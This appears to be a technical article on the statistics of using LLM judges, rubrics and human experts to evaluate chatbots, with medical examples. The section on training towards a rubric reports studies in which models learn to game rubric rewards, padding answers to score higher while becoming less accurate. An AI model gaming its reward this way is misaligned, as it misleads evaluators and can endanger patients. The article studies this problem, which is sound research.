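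A single weight can waste information if the judge is good on some answers and bad on others. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the judge's score rises with the true value on half of the items and falls with it on the other half. The overall correlation is zero, so tuned PPI gives the judge zero weight. Using the judge only on the first half cuts the variance by up to 16% and leaves the estimate unbiased. In practice, the evaluator has to find where the judge is useful from the data, which is harder with few labels.

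### Correcting by the judge's error rates

An older method comes from medical screening, where a test with known error rates can reveal how common a disease is. The *Rogan–Gladen estimator* uses the share of wrong answers that the judge catches (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake (the false positive rate, FPR):

corrected rate = (judge's rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

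In the example, the TPR is 26/36, or 72.2%, and the FPR is 20/364, or 5.5%. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.055) / (0.722 − 0.055), or about 9.7%. Its standard error is about 2.0 points, which makes it only as precise as an estimate from 210 physician labels alone, so the company would do better to ignore the judge.

The formula uses the physicians' labels only to measure the judge and leaves out their direct evidence that 9% of answers are wrong. Dividing by TPR − FPR then magnifies the noise, more so the worse the judge is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with the same labels and large samples, plain PPI has a smaller variance than this formula unless the judge is perfect. Tuned PPI has the smallest variance possible for right-or-wrong labels. A method that models the judge's error rates can be asymptotically as precise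 as tuned PPI if it fits the two rates and the chatbot's error rate to all the labels by maximum likelihood.

Error-rate correction has the smaller standard error when the evaluator already knows the judge's error rates from a much larger set of labels. If the company knew both rates exactly, its standard error would fall to 0.5 points, and the judge's labels would be worth more than 3,300 physician labels. The method also works when the labelled set has an unusual share of wrong answers, for example because the evaluator included extra wrong answers to train a judge. Plain PPI would give a biased result in that case. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model.

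That is safe only if the rates stay the same. Suppose the judge's FPR is 7.5% on a new version of the chatbot, perhaps because the answers are longer, and the company still assumes 5.5%. Its estimate will be 2.7 points too high. In Fiedler's biology comparison, reusing one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 with the other, far worse than no correction. With the first judge, the gap between TPR and FPR was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen, so the formula divided by a small number that was also wrong for one of the models.

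Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left intervals too wide to use. Tuned PPI, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points with one judge and 13.7 with the other. Gemma was in fact ahead, but by only 4.8 points, and the interval around the first estimate lay entirely above that figure. Tuned PPI relies mainly on the human labels when a judge is this weak, and the two judges gave similar results, so an unlucky sample of labelled questions may explain the overestimates.

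On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the judges' error rates did not clearly differ between the models. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates still gave Qwen a false lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. When two models are close, finding no clear difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify using the same rates for both.

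The judge's error rates are also useful for pass-or-fail decisions. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that limits the chance of passing an unsafe model. Suppose the company has to show that its chatbot's error rate is below 12%. If the rate were exactly 12%, the judge would flag 0.722 × 12% + 0.055 × 88% = 13.5% of answers. To allow for chance, including the uncertainty in the judge's two measured rates, the test requires a figure below 11.2%. The judge flagged 12%, so the chatbot fails. It would have passed on the physicians' labels alone, since 36 wrong answers in 400 are few enough to rule out a rate of 12% at the usual 5% level. Feng and colleagues accept that their test has less statistical power than PPI, but evaluators can use it to work out how good a judge has to be before using one is better than relying on experts alone.

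### Small samples

All these formulas assume a fair number of labels. With only 15, there would be a 24% chance that the sample contained no wrong answers, and a 31% chance that the judge and the physicians agreed on all 15 answers. In that second case, PPI would treat the judge as perfect and report far too narrow an interval. To guard against this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the sample, with the judge making one error in each direction.

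Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition, and never fewer than 15. These rules of thumb suit rating scales better than rare errors. For a chatbot that is wrong 9% of the time, 30 labels would include about three wrong answers, which is very little evidence of what the judge misses. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, where the labels are about as informative as one and a half times as many labels without the judge, and not worth using when ρ² is below 0.2. The judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.36, just below the recommended level.

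The evaluator must also keep the labels used for correction separate from those used to improve the judge. If the evaluator rewrites the judge's instructions after looking at its mistakes, the judge will do unusually well on those answers, and a correction based on the same labels will underestimate its bias on the others.

Choosing the weight λ from few labels adds error, so tuned PPI can do worse in practice than its formula implies. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on three pairs of models from Arena, with 414 to 494 real votes per pair, and treated a random tenth of the votes as the human labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with tuned PPI, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with the error-rate formula. A simple calculation from the 41 to 49 human votes alone gives a narrower interval, about 0.24 to 0.26 wide,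 so correcting the judges, which predicted these votes poorly, seems to have gained nothing. Using the judges without correction was worse, since in several cases the intervals never contained the true win rate.

An evaluator can also accept a little bias in exchange for less random error. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the chatbot's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but restrict the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the labelled answers. These ranges narrow as more labels arrive. This method cut the squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Estimating the rates separately for answers grouped by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were the fewest labels.

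### The factor-two limit

A better judge has a higher correlation with experts and saves more labels. But companies most want to evaluate their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. For that case, Dorner and colleagues prove a limit from four premises:

1. Every answer is either right or wrong, and the judge labels it as one or the other.
2. Experts label a random sample of answers, and the judge labels those and any number of others.
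3. The estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels, not the content of the answers.
4. The judge agrees with the experts at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

It follows that the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed for a given precision.

The proof begins with the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be. Under the first three premises, the bound equals the variance of tuned PPI, so no unbiased estimator can have lower variance, and the sample efficiency factor cannot exceed 1 / (1 − ρ²). The rest of the proof shows that the fourth premise keeps ρ² at or below one half. Dorner and colleagues write ρ² as a function of the judge's agreement rate, the model's lead over the judge and the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, then use calculus to check every point where the function could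 reach its maximum.

An example shows why the limit is about two. Suppose a model gets 9,000 of 10,000 answers right, and a judge also makes 1,000 mistakes. The judge's mistakes do the least damage if it flags all 1,000 wrong answers and also flags 1,000 right ones. Every answer it passes is then right, but a flagged answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and only the experts can establish that proportion. In this case, ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. The factor approaches 2 as both error rates approach zero. With any other pattern of mistakes, the factor is smaller. If the model is right wherever the judge is right, as in the reversed ranking, the factor is at most 1.125.

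The limit rises gradually as the judge becomes more accurate than the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the factor is at most 2/ε. In the physicians' sample, the judge made 30 mistakes and the chatbot made 36, so the fourth premise narrowly fails and the limit is 2.4. The actual factor was 1.53.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible factor for real models. On MMLU, it was below two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 predicted which of two chatbot answers experts would prefer, it came close to two for some models.

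Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects hardly changed the result. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below two in every subject. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends on how strong the judge is relative to the model it evaluates. It therefore also applies to newer judges if the models under test have improved as much.

A judge can be more useful if it gives a probability instead of a verdict. The factor-of-two limit on label savings still holds for tuned PPI if the judge's probabilities, once recalibrated to match how often answers are right, give the true label an average probability no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy. Dorner and colleagues did not prove that other estimators have the same limit. In their test, probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B always saved more labels than its verdicts did. The savings factor stayed below two for models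 about as strong as the judge or stronger, and rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

When experts also give scores, a single weight may not be the best correction. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the judge's scores of 1, 2 and 3 corresponded to true averages of 1, 2 and up to 9. Tuned PPI stayed valid, but estimating the average expert score separately for each of the judge's scores gave narrower intervals.

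The theorem also applies when the judge is a crowd of people. If the crowd's majority verdict is right less often than the chatbot, crowd labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. A more accurate crowd can still be biased and need correcting. The crowd described earlier accepted half of a chatbot's wrong answers, so it reported an error rate of 5% instead of 10%. A sample of expert labels would correct that estimate, and unlimited crowd labels would reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of 1.9.

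### Is judging easier than answering?

The fourth premise compares how well a judge judges with how well a model answers. If judging is much easier than answering, a judge could evaluate a model stronger than itself and save far more than half of the labels. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a specialised judge could do the same where there is plenty of data to train it.

Judging can sometimes be made easier by having a physician write a reference answer to each question, so that the judge only has to compare the chatbot's answer with the physician's. The company pays for the reference answers once and can reuse them for every later version of the chatbot, but they don't help with new questions from patients.

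The MMLU experiments cannot settle the matter, because the judge had to answer each question to mark it. MT-Bench is a better test, since choosing between two answers is a different task from writing them, and the factor still stayed below two. Fiedler's results are also discouraging. Gemma 4 31B judged answers from Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model, yet the gap between its TPR and FPR was only 0.18 on biology. The gap was 0.64 on mathematics, so the difficulty of judging seems to depend heavily on the subject. In the *TASTE* study of research proposals, the best model matched experts' preferences only 60% of the time, though the experts themselves often disagreed.

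Saving much more than half of the labels requires an extremely good judge. For physicians to label a tenth as many answers, ρ would have to be about 0.95. If the chatbot is wrong 9% of the time and the judge's false alarms are as common as its missed errors, the judge would have to agree with physicians on about 99.2% of answers.

Physicians may not agree with each other that often. A judge cannot predict one physician's quirks, so if two physicians' labels correlate at 0.7 and their quirks are independent, a judge's ρ² with either physician cannot exceed 0.7. This limits the factor to at most 3.3, even for a flawless judge. Using the consensus of several physicians as the expert label would raise the limit, but each label would cost more.

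Methods that drop the limit's other premises can also do somewhat better. Shen and colleagues reduce the error by giving up unbiasedness, and Xu and Sun do so by using information about the items as well as their labels. Choosing which answers the experts read can save labels with or without a judge. Even within the limit, a judge can be worthwhile, since halving a $20,000 bill for 400 labels saves a company $10,000. But the company should not expect a judge weaker than its chatbot to replace nearly all of its physicians.

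### Rankings from unevenly chosen votes

Expert labels and crowd votes can both be too few to separate closely matched models. In an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics ranking, the top model's rank could lie anywhere from 1 to 29 (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*). The top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each. The width of a model's range reflects how many rivals the votes cannot place clearly above or below it. The votes do not rule out 29th place for the top model, but this does not mean that 29th is as likely as first.

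An LLM judge could help to narrow these ranges, but ordinary PPI assumes a random sample of votes. A voting site chooses its comparisons using earlier votes, for example by showing close rivals more often. Sargent and colleagues propose a method called PP-Rank that allows for this:

1. The judge predicts which answer people would prefer, for every pair of models, on a large set of prompts without votes.
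2. For each real vote, the method measures the gap between the vote and the judge's prediction, and divides it by the probability with which the site chose that pair (inverse-probability weighting).
3. Each pair of models can have its own weight λ, so the method can rely on the judge for some pairs and ignore it for others.
4. The method combines the predictions and corrections into one score per model. The chance that people prefer model j to model k is 1 / (1 + exp(−(βⱼ − βₖ))), where βⱼ and βₖ are the two scores.
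5. It calculates confidence intervals for all the differences between scores at once, and counts how many rivals are clearly better or clearly worse than each model.

The judge is most useful for pairs that the site rarely shows. If a pair has a 1% chance of appearing, the method multiplies each gap between a vote and the judge's prediction by 100. Accurate predictions keep these gaps small, so a few votes don't dominate the result.

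Sargent and colleagues tested the method on ten models with 10,000 simulated votes and the judge's predictions for another 30,000 prompts. In the simulation, the site usually compared two of the current top five models, but chose a pair at random a tenth of the time. For at least one pair of models, the 90% intervals from ordinary tuned PPI never contained the true difference. PP-Rank's intervals contained the true difference about as often as they were supposed to. PP-Rank also reduced the squared error by 36% compared with using the votes alone with the same weighting, which is equivalent to having about 55% more votes.

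In a simulation, votes on random pairs proved which model was best 38% of the time. Concentrating the votes on models that might still be first raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%. However, the simulated votes came from a language model trained to score answers, and the judge may have predicted these more easily than it would predict people's votes. Even in the simulation, the ranges of possible ranks shrank by only 10%, so PP-Rank alone would probably leave many positions in Arena's mathematics ranking unsettled.

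A site also cannot stop showing people a pair of models just because it has a judge. Sargent and colleagues prove that if people's preferences on a prompt vary and the chance of showing a pair shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can improve at the usual speed, whatever fixed judge the site uses. Normally, four times as many visits halve the error. But if the chance of showing a pair on visit t is 1/√t, a million visits yield about 2,000 votes on that pair and four million yield about 4,000, so the error falls by only 29%. The estimate may still become accurate eventually. A judge could remove the need for people only by reproducing every individual vote, which is impossible when two people may vote differently on the same prompt and answers.

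A good judge allows a site to choose fewer pairs at random. PP-Rank uses the incoming votes to estimate how far the site can reduce random choice without losing precision, which lets the site avoid expensive models more often. In a simulation with four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens (fragments of text), this cut the cost of running the models by 53% when the judge gave the true probability of each preference, by 14% with a mediocre judge and by almost nothing with a useless one.

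## Writing expert judgement down as a rubric

Correcting a judge's scores requires new expert labels whenever the chatbot changes. An expert can instead write a rubric listing what a good answer must contain, and non-experts or an LLM judge can check answers against it. The company pays for the rubric once and can apply it to any number of answers.

How much a rubric saves depends on how often the same questions are reused. Suppose a physician who earns $150 an hour takes an hour to write the criteria for one health question. That costs as much as three expert labels at $50 each. If every version of a chatbot is tested on the same questions, the rubric is cheaper than physicians' labels from the fourth version onwards. Writing separate criteria for 10,000 different patients' questions would cost $1.5 million, three times the price of having a physician label every answer.

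### Grading one answer

Suppose a parent asks whether to give paracetamol to a four-year-old with a fever of 39 °C. The chatbot recommends 15 mg per kilogram of body weight and plenty of fluids, but mentions no warning signs. A physician has written four criteria for this question:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a dose based on the child's weight | 3 | Yes | 3 |
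| Names symptoms that need urgent care, such as difficulty breathing | 5 | No | 0 |
| Recommends fluids | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can seriously harm children | −8 | No | 0 |

The score is the points earned divided by the sum of the positive points, so this answer gets 5/10, or 50%. If it had also recommended aspirin, the total would have been −3, which the usual formula counts as zero.

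### General rubrics, specific rubrics and reference answers

These four criteria are *question-specific*. A *general rubric* applies the same criteria to every answer, such as being medically correct and easy to follow. It covers new questions without further expert work, but the judge has to supply the medical knowledge.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared general and more specific rubrics on 490 medical questions, each with a correct and a false answer. With a general rubric, how often the correct answer scored higher depended heavily on which of three LLM judges graded the pair. More specific criteria narrowed the gap between the judges. Most of the benefit came from criteria that stated a fact to check. Without those criteria, 39% of the hardest pairs received tied scores under the most detailed rubrics, compared with 3.6% when they were included.

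An expert can write a *reference answer* instead of criteria. This works best when a question has only one correct answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a reference helped a judge on such questions but could make it worse on news summaries, which can be good in many ways. Giving the judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

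A model can also turn reference answers into rubrics, which would save even more expert time. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubric scores with preferences between outputs, notes that such rubrics have seemed about as informative as those written by experts, but only in fields with unusually clean reference answers. Whether this holds for work that depends more on professional judgement is an open question.

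### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of health chatbots, in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets it. HealthBench also has 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians validated, for critical behaviour such as referring emergencies.

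OpenAI checked the grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians on the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the data from that check, in which 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements, usually two for each combination of answer and criterion. The grader had a macro-F1 of 0.709 out of 1, and physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. The grader therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves. The check did not cover the thousands of question-specific criteria, which could be easier or harder to grade.

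The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, this corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4. A physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, so differences in strictness between physicians were not the main cause of the disagreement.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain. More complete test questions would therefore reduce disagreement, but ambiguous or missing context explained only about 3% of its variation. Most of the rest is unexplained. Some of it may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently, but no physician was shown the same case twice to measure this.

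How physicians combine requirements also affects scores. Suppose a four-point criterion requires an answer to name a drug and its dose. An answer that names only the drug earns nothing, but it would earn two points if the physician split the criterion into two worth two points each. If the criterion had accepted either the drug or the dose, splitting it would instead cut the answer's points from four to two. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) split such criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark based on clinicians' chats, and graded the same answers again. Scores on the affected conversations moved by up to 15.9 percentage points, though the order of the six models did not change. Shifts like these could determine whether a chatbot reaches a score a company requires for release, such as 80%, even when they don't affect which chatbot ranks highest.

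### Whole answers or single sentences

An evaluator can also try to make judgements more reliable by having raters look at smaller pieces of text, as Bologna and colleagues did with 300 answers to patients' questions written by doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three of six physicians rated each answer using written definitions and examples of correctness, relevance and communication of risks, which amounted to a general rubric.

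As described earlier, rating single sentences made the physicians agree more on correctness and less on relevance. For communication of risks, kappa rose from 0.24 to either 0.27 or 0.43, depending on how the researchers combined the sentence ratings, so the benefit is unclear. A rater can often judge whether a sentence is true by reading it alone, but relevance depends on the whole answer, and no single sentence shows that a warning is missing. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists of risks, which a question-specific rubric would include.

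Rating sentences need not take longer than rating whole answers. The physicians normally rated six sentences per answer, but ratings of three randomly chosen sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with the full ratings, and would take about as long as rating the whole answer once. Three sentences are enough to estimate a chatbot's average quality, but too few to check that an individual answer is safe. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is dangerous, a random three will miss it 62.5% of the time.

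The researchers gave the same instructions to an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. On correctness and relevance, it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, and sometimes better. Rating sentence by sentence helped the judge less than it helped the physicians. On a three-point scale, its agreement with the physicians improved for correctness and risks but fell for relevance. When the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, so that one incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect, agreement fell on all three qualities.

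### Experts who criticise instead of writing

Experts can contribute to a rubric without writing it themselves. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, describe a method that they tested at Microsoft on business briefs about public companies:

1. Three chatbots answer each question.
2. Finance professionals compare the answers, choose the best, and write what they liked about it and what they would improve.
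3. A language model summarises the critiques and uses them to revise an existing rubric, adding new criteria only where the critiques reveal a gap.
4. The model also rewrites the answers, so that evaluators can use them as reference answers.

In all, 411 professionals wrote 3,853 critiques on 520 questions. Each critique took under five minutes, while Ling and colleagues estimate that an expert would need two to four hours to write an answer. This comparison makes the method look somewhat faster than it is, because about seven experts critiqued each question. Each expert took 20 to 30 minutes to critique ten questions, so each question took roughly 15 to 22 minutes of expert time in total. Experts earned $15 for ten critiques, so their combined pay was about $11 per question.

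Another 100 professionals rated original and rewritten answers to 50 questions without knowing which were which. The originals, which were the first group's favourites, averaged 6.87 out of 10, and the versions revised using the experts' written comments averaged 7.33. Versions from a model that saw only which answers the experts had preferred averaged 7.29, so the comments made no clear difference to average quality. The model with the comments added tables and summaries more often, while the other was better at cutting irrelevant material.

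The best answers, originally rated 9 or 10, lost 2.2 points on average after revision, which Ling and colleagues attribute to unnecessary restructuring. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since only about ten people rated each answer and the highest averages probably included some luck. The 50 questions were also those on which the first group had agreed most, and the study did not compare the revised answers with ones written by experts. The study therefore shows a modest improvement on good chatbot answers, but does not show that the method can match expert writing.

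The critiques produced criteria for depth, clarity, structure, summaries and citations, but none that covers whether the figures in a brief are right. Ling and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone where facts or numbers need precise checking.

### A perfect score for a dangerous answer

Suppose the chatbot tells the parent to give 150 mg of paracetamol per kilogram instead of 15, which could damage the child's liver. It also lists the warning signs, recommends fluids and does not mention aspirin. The answer gives a dose based on weight, so it meets every positive criterion and scores 100%. A knowledgeable judge might notice the error, but the rubric has no criterion that deducts points for it.

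The physician could add the correct dose to the rubric, but each such fix covers only a mistake that somebody has thought of. The next answer might give the right dose and also recommend an adult cold remedy that contains more paracetamol.

Farrow and colleagues tested whether real rubrics have the same weakness. They had a language model that couldn't see the criteria insert one medical error into each of a set of chatbot answers, then graded both versions. One error made a dose a hundred times too high without changing the score. On HealthBench, the original beat the faulty version in 59.9% of pairs, counting a tie as half a win, where chance would give 50%. The result on HealthBench Professional was close to chance, probably in part because it had about two criteria per question, while HealthBench had eleven. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks they tried.

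Two clinicians reviewed each of 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of these reviews the clinician judged that the planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The clinicians agreed strongly that wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds mattered, but these were among the errors that the rubrics detected worst. Errors that chatbots make on their own may be easier or harder to catch than planted ones.

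Adding a criterion for each known type of error helped the grader catch 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments, but these criteria specified exactly which kind of error to look for. The grader also often labelled real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended.

Farrow and colleagues also had a model search for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs where the rubric had given equal scores. This caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked how many of those flagged claims were wrong. If most were right, a physician following up the flags would spend much of the time reading sound answers.

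### Training a model towards a rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train models. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A gap in the rubric does more harm in training than in a one-off test, because the model can learn to exploit it (*reward hacking*).

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's faults from the rubric's. They trained a small model on medical questions and had three stronger models check the training judge's decisions. With a weak judge, the share of newly earned criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, often because the answer had met only part of a criterion. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

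The problem remained when the model was trained with the stronger judge. The three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or being verifiably correct. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this imbalance encouraged the model to add material, but they did not test a more balanced rubric.

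*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames adding up points. If a rubric has 30 criteria of equal weight, an answer that leaves out the emergency referral can still score 97%. In this study, training on summed criteria raised a small model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were left out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

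Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it, brought the consensus score back up to 34.9. Rewriting each group as a single requirement, with a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score to 36.8. Both scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1, because the trained model could still gain points by adding material that satisfied another group. Language models did the grading in both studies, so clinicians might judge the damage to be larger or smaller.

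Developers can also revise the rubric as the model learns. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compared answers from the model being trained with those from a reference model and turned the differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. The rubrics for DR Tulu, a research assistant described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), are updated with penalties for tricks that appear during training.

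*CARE* (2026), another method for revising rubrics, distinguishes criteria with loopholes from rubrics that lack a needed criterion. Rewording can close a loophole, and *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before training. A missing criterion is harder to fix, because somebody has to notice the bad behaviour first. If the model being trained gradually starts to give wrong doses, and neither the judge nor the model that writes new criteria recognises them as wrong, revision will not help. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria during training to make the rubric harder to exploit, but this cannot supply missing criteria.

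Revising the rubric also changes the scale, so the company has to regrade old answers before it can compare versions of its chatbot. An LLM judge can do that cheaply. To find out whether the chatbot has improved in ways the rubric does not cover, the company needs evidence from outside the training process, such as scores on criteria the developers held back, or the judgements of physicians who read a random sample of answers without the rubric.

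## Dividing the work between people and models, and assisting raters

To correct a chatbot's wrong answers, a company needs a reliable label for every answer, not just an estimate of the error rate. An LLM judge can supply most of these labels cheaply, so the company has to decide which answers people should label instead.

### Routing by confidence

*Confidence-based routing* accepts the judge's label when the judge's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise asks a person. The confidence may be a probability that the judge outputs, or the share of repeated runs that produce the same label.

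Suppose a judge, like the one in the earlier example, agrees with physicians on 92.5% of 10,000 answers. It is confident about 9,000 answers and right on 96% of them, but right on only 61% of the other 1,000. If physicians label those 1,000, and their labels count as correct, 96.4% of all the labels will be right. The physicians cost $50,000, compared with $500,000 for full expert review. The 360 wrong labels are all among the 9,000 answers that no physician read.

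The general formula is

combined accuracy = a + s × (h − m)

where a is the judge's accuracy on all outputs, s is the share of outputs that go to people, h is people's accuracy on that share and m is the judge's accuracy on it. In the example, this is 92.5% + 0.1 × (100% − 61%) = 96.4%.

Routing therefore works under two conditions. First, the judge must be wrong more often when its confidence is low. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the judge would be right on 92.5% of the 1,000 answers, as it is overall, and the physicians would correct 75 labels instead of 390, at $667 per correction instead of $128. Second, people must do better than the judge on the outputs they receive. Crowd workers who were right on 55% of the doubtful answers would lower the combined accuracy to 91.9%, however good they were on ordinary ones.

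Confidence can be accurate on average and still be useless for routing. A judge that is right 92.5% of the time and reports 92.5% confidence in every label is perfectly *calibrated*, but its confidence can't be used to choose which labels to check. Routing needs *discrimination*, the ability to separate correct labels from wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that confidence separates them no better than chance.

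People can meet the second condition even if they are worse than the judge overall, provided they make different mistakes. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, showed this with 171 neuroscience experts and three versions of Meta's Llama 2. Experts and models chose which of two abstracts reported a study's real results. A logistic regression then combined the choices, with evidence for the first abstract equal to

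β₀ + β_H × x_H + β_M × x_M

Here x_H and x_M are the person's and the model's confidence, positive if they chose the first abstract and negative if they chose the second. The regression learns the weights β from past cases, so a confident expert can outweigh an unsure model. Adding a person improved every combination of models, even though the models were slightly more accurate than the experts. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately avoided the strongest models, because a person can add little to a much better model. Their method also needs a person's judgement on every item, so it raises accuracy without saving expert time.

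### Checking facts in chatbot answers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the reference. The raters in the test came from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, so the results describe crowd workers rather than experts.

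The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained to check a sentence in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select word-for-word quotations from the results.
4. Explain whether the quotations support each claim.
5. Label the sentence accurate only if every claim is accurate.

The researchers ran the judge 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common label. They used the share of the remaining results with that label as the judge's confidence, which could range from 0.5 to 1.

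The judge was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of five or six raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the judge was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%. Using the raters' labels for those sentences and the judge's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.012).

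The gain was small partly because people never saw many of the judge's mistakes. The judge mislabelled about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of these were among the 280 doubtful ones. The raters cut those 111 errors to about 80. The other 125 were in sentences the judge labelled with higher confidence, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. A higher threshold would send people more of these errors, but also many sentences that the judge labels better than they do. Above a threshold of about 0.74, routing no longer beat the judge alone.

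Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among the best on these same sentences, which makes the 89.3% slightly optimistic. The threshold beat the judge again when they collected new ratings later, so the gain did not depend on the first set of ratings, but they did not test it on new sentences.

### What to show the rater

A rater who receives a doubtful sentence could also see what the judge found. The danger is *over-reliance*, trusting a model when it is wrong and so doing worse than without its help. To find out which kinds of help avoid this, Jain and colleagues showed nine groups of raters different parts of the judge's output and gave a tenth group no help. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for three of the groups.

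| Raters saw | All doubtful sentences | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the judge | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

Showing raters the judge's verdict and reasoning raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the judge was right and lowered it by about 16 when the judge was wrong. The judge was wrong on 40% of the doubtful sentences, so the losses cancelled most of the gains. It was wrong on only 12% of all 1,918 sentences, where the same effects would have produced a clear improvement. Help that works well in a test on all outputs can therefore fail on the outputs that people receive. A rater who always followed the verdict would be right on 60.5% of the doubtful sentences, the same as the judge,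 so routing those sentences to people would gain nothing.

*Evidence-only assistance*, which shows raters quotations but not the judge's reasoning or verdict, helped when the judge was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Raters still had to reach their own conclusion, and the quotations may have been sound even where the judge misread them. The statistical support is modest. Of nine kinds of help, only this one clearly beat no help, and its p-value of 0.023 would not pass a strict correction for nine comparisons, which requires a value below about 0.006. It did significantly better than showing the verdict with a confidence score and better than a debate format with arguments for both labels, but not significantly better than the other six.

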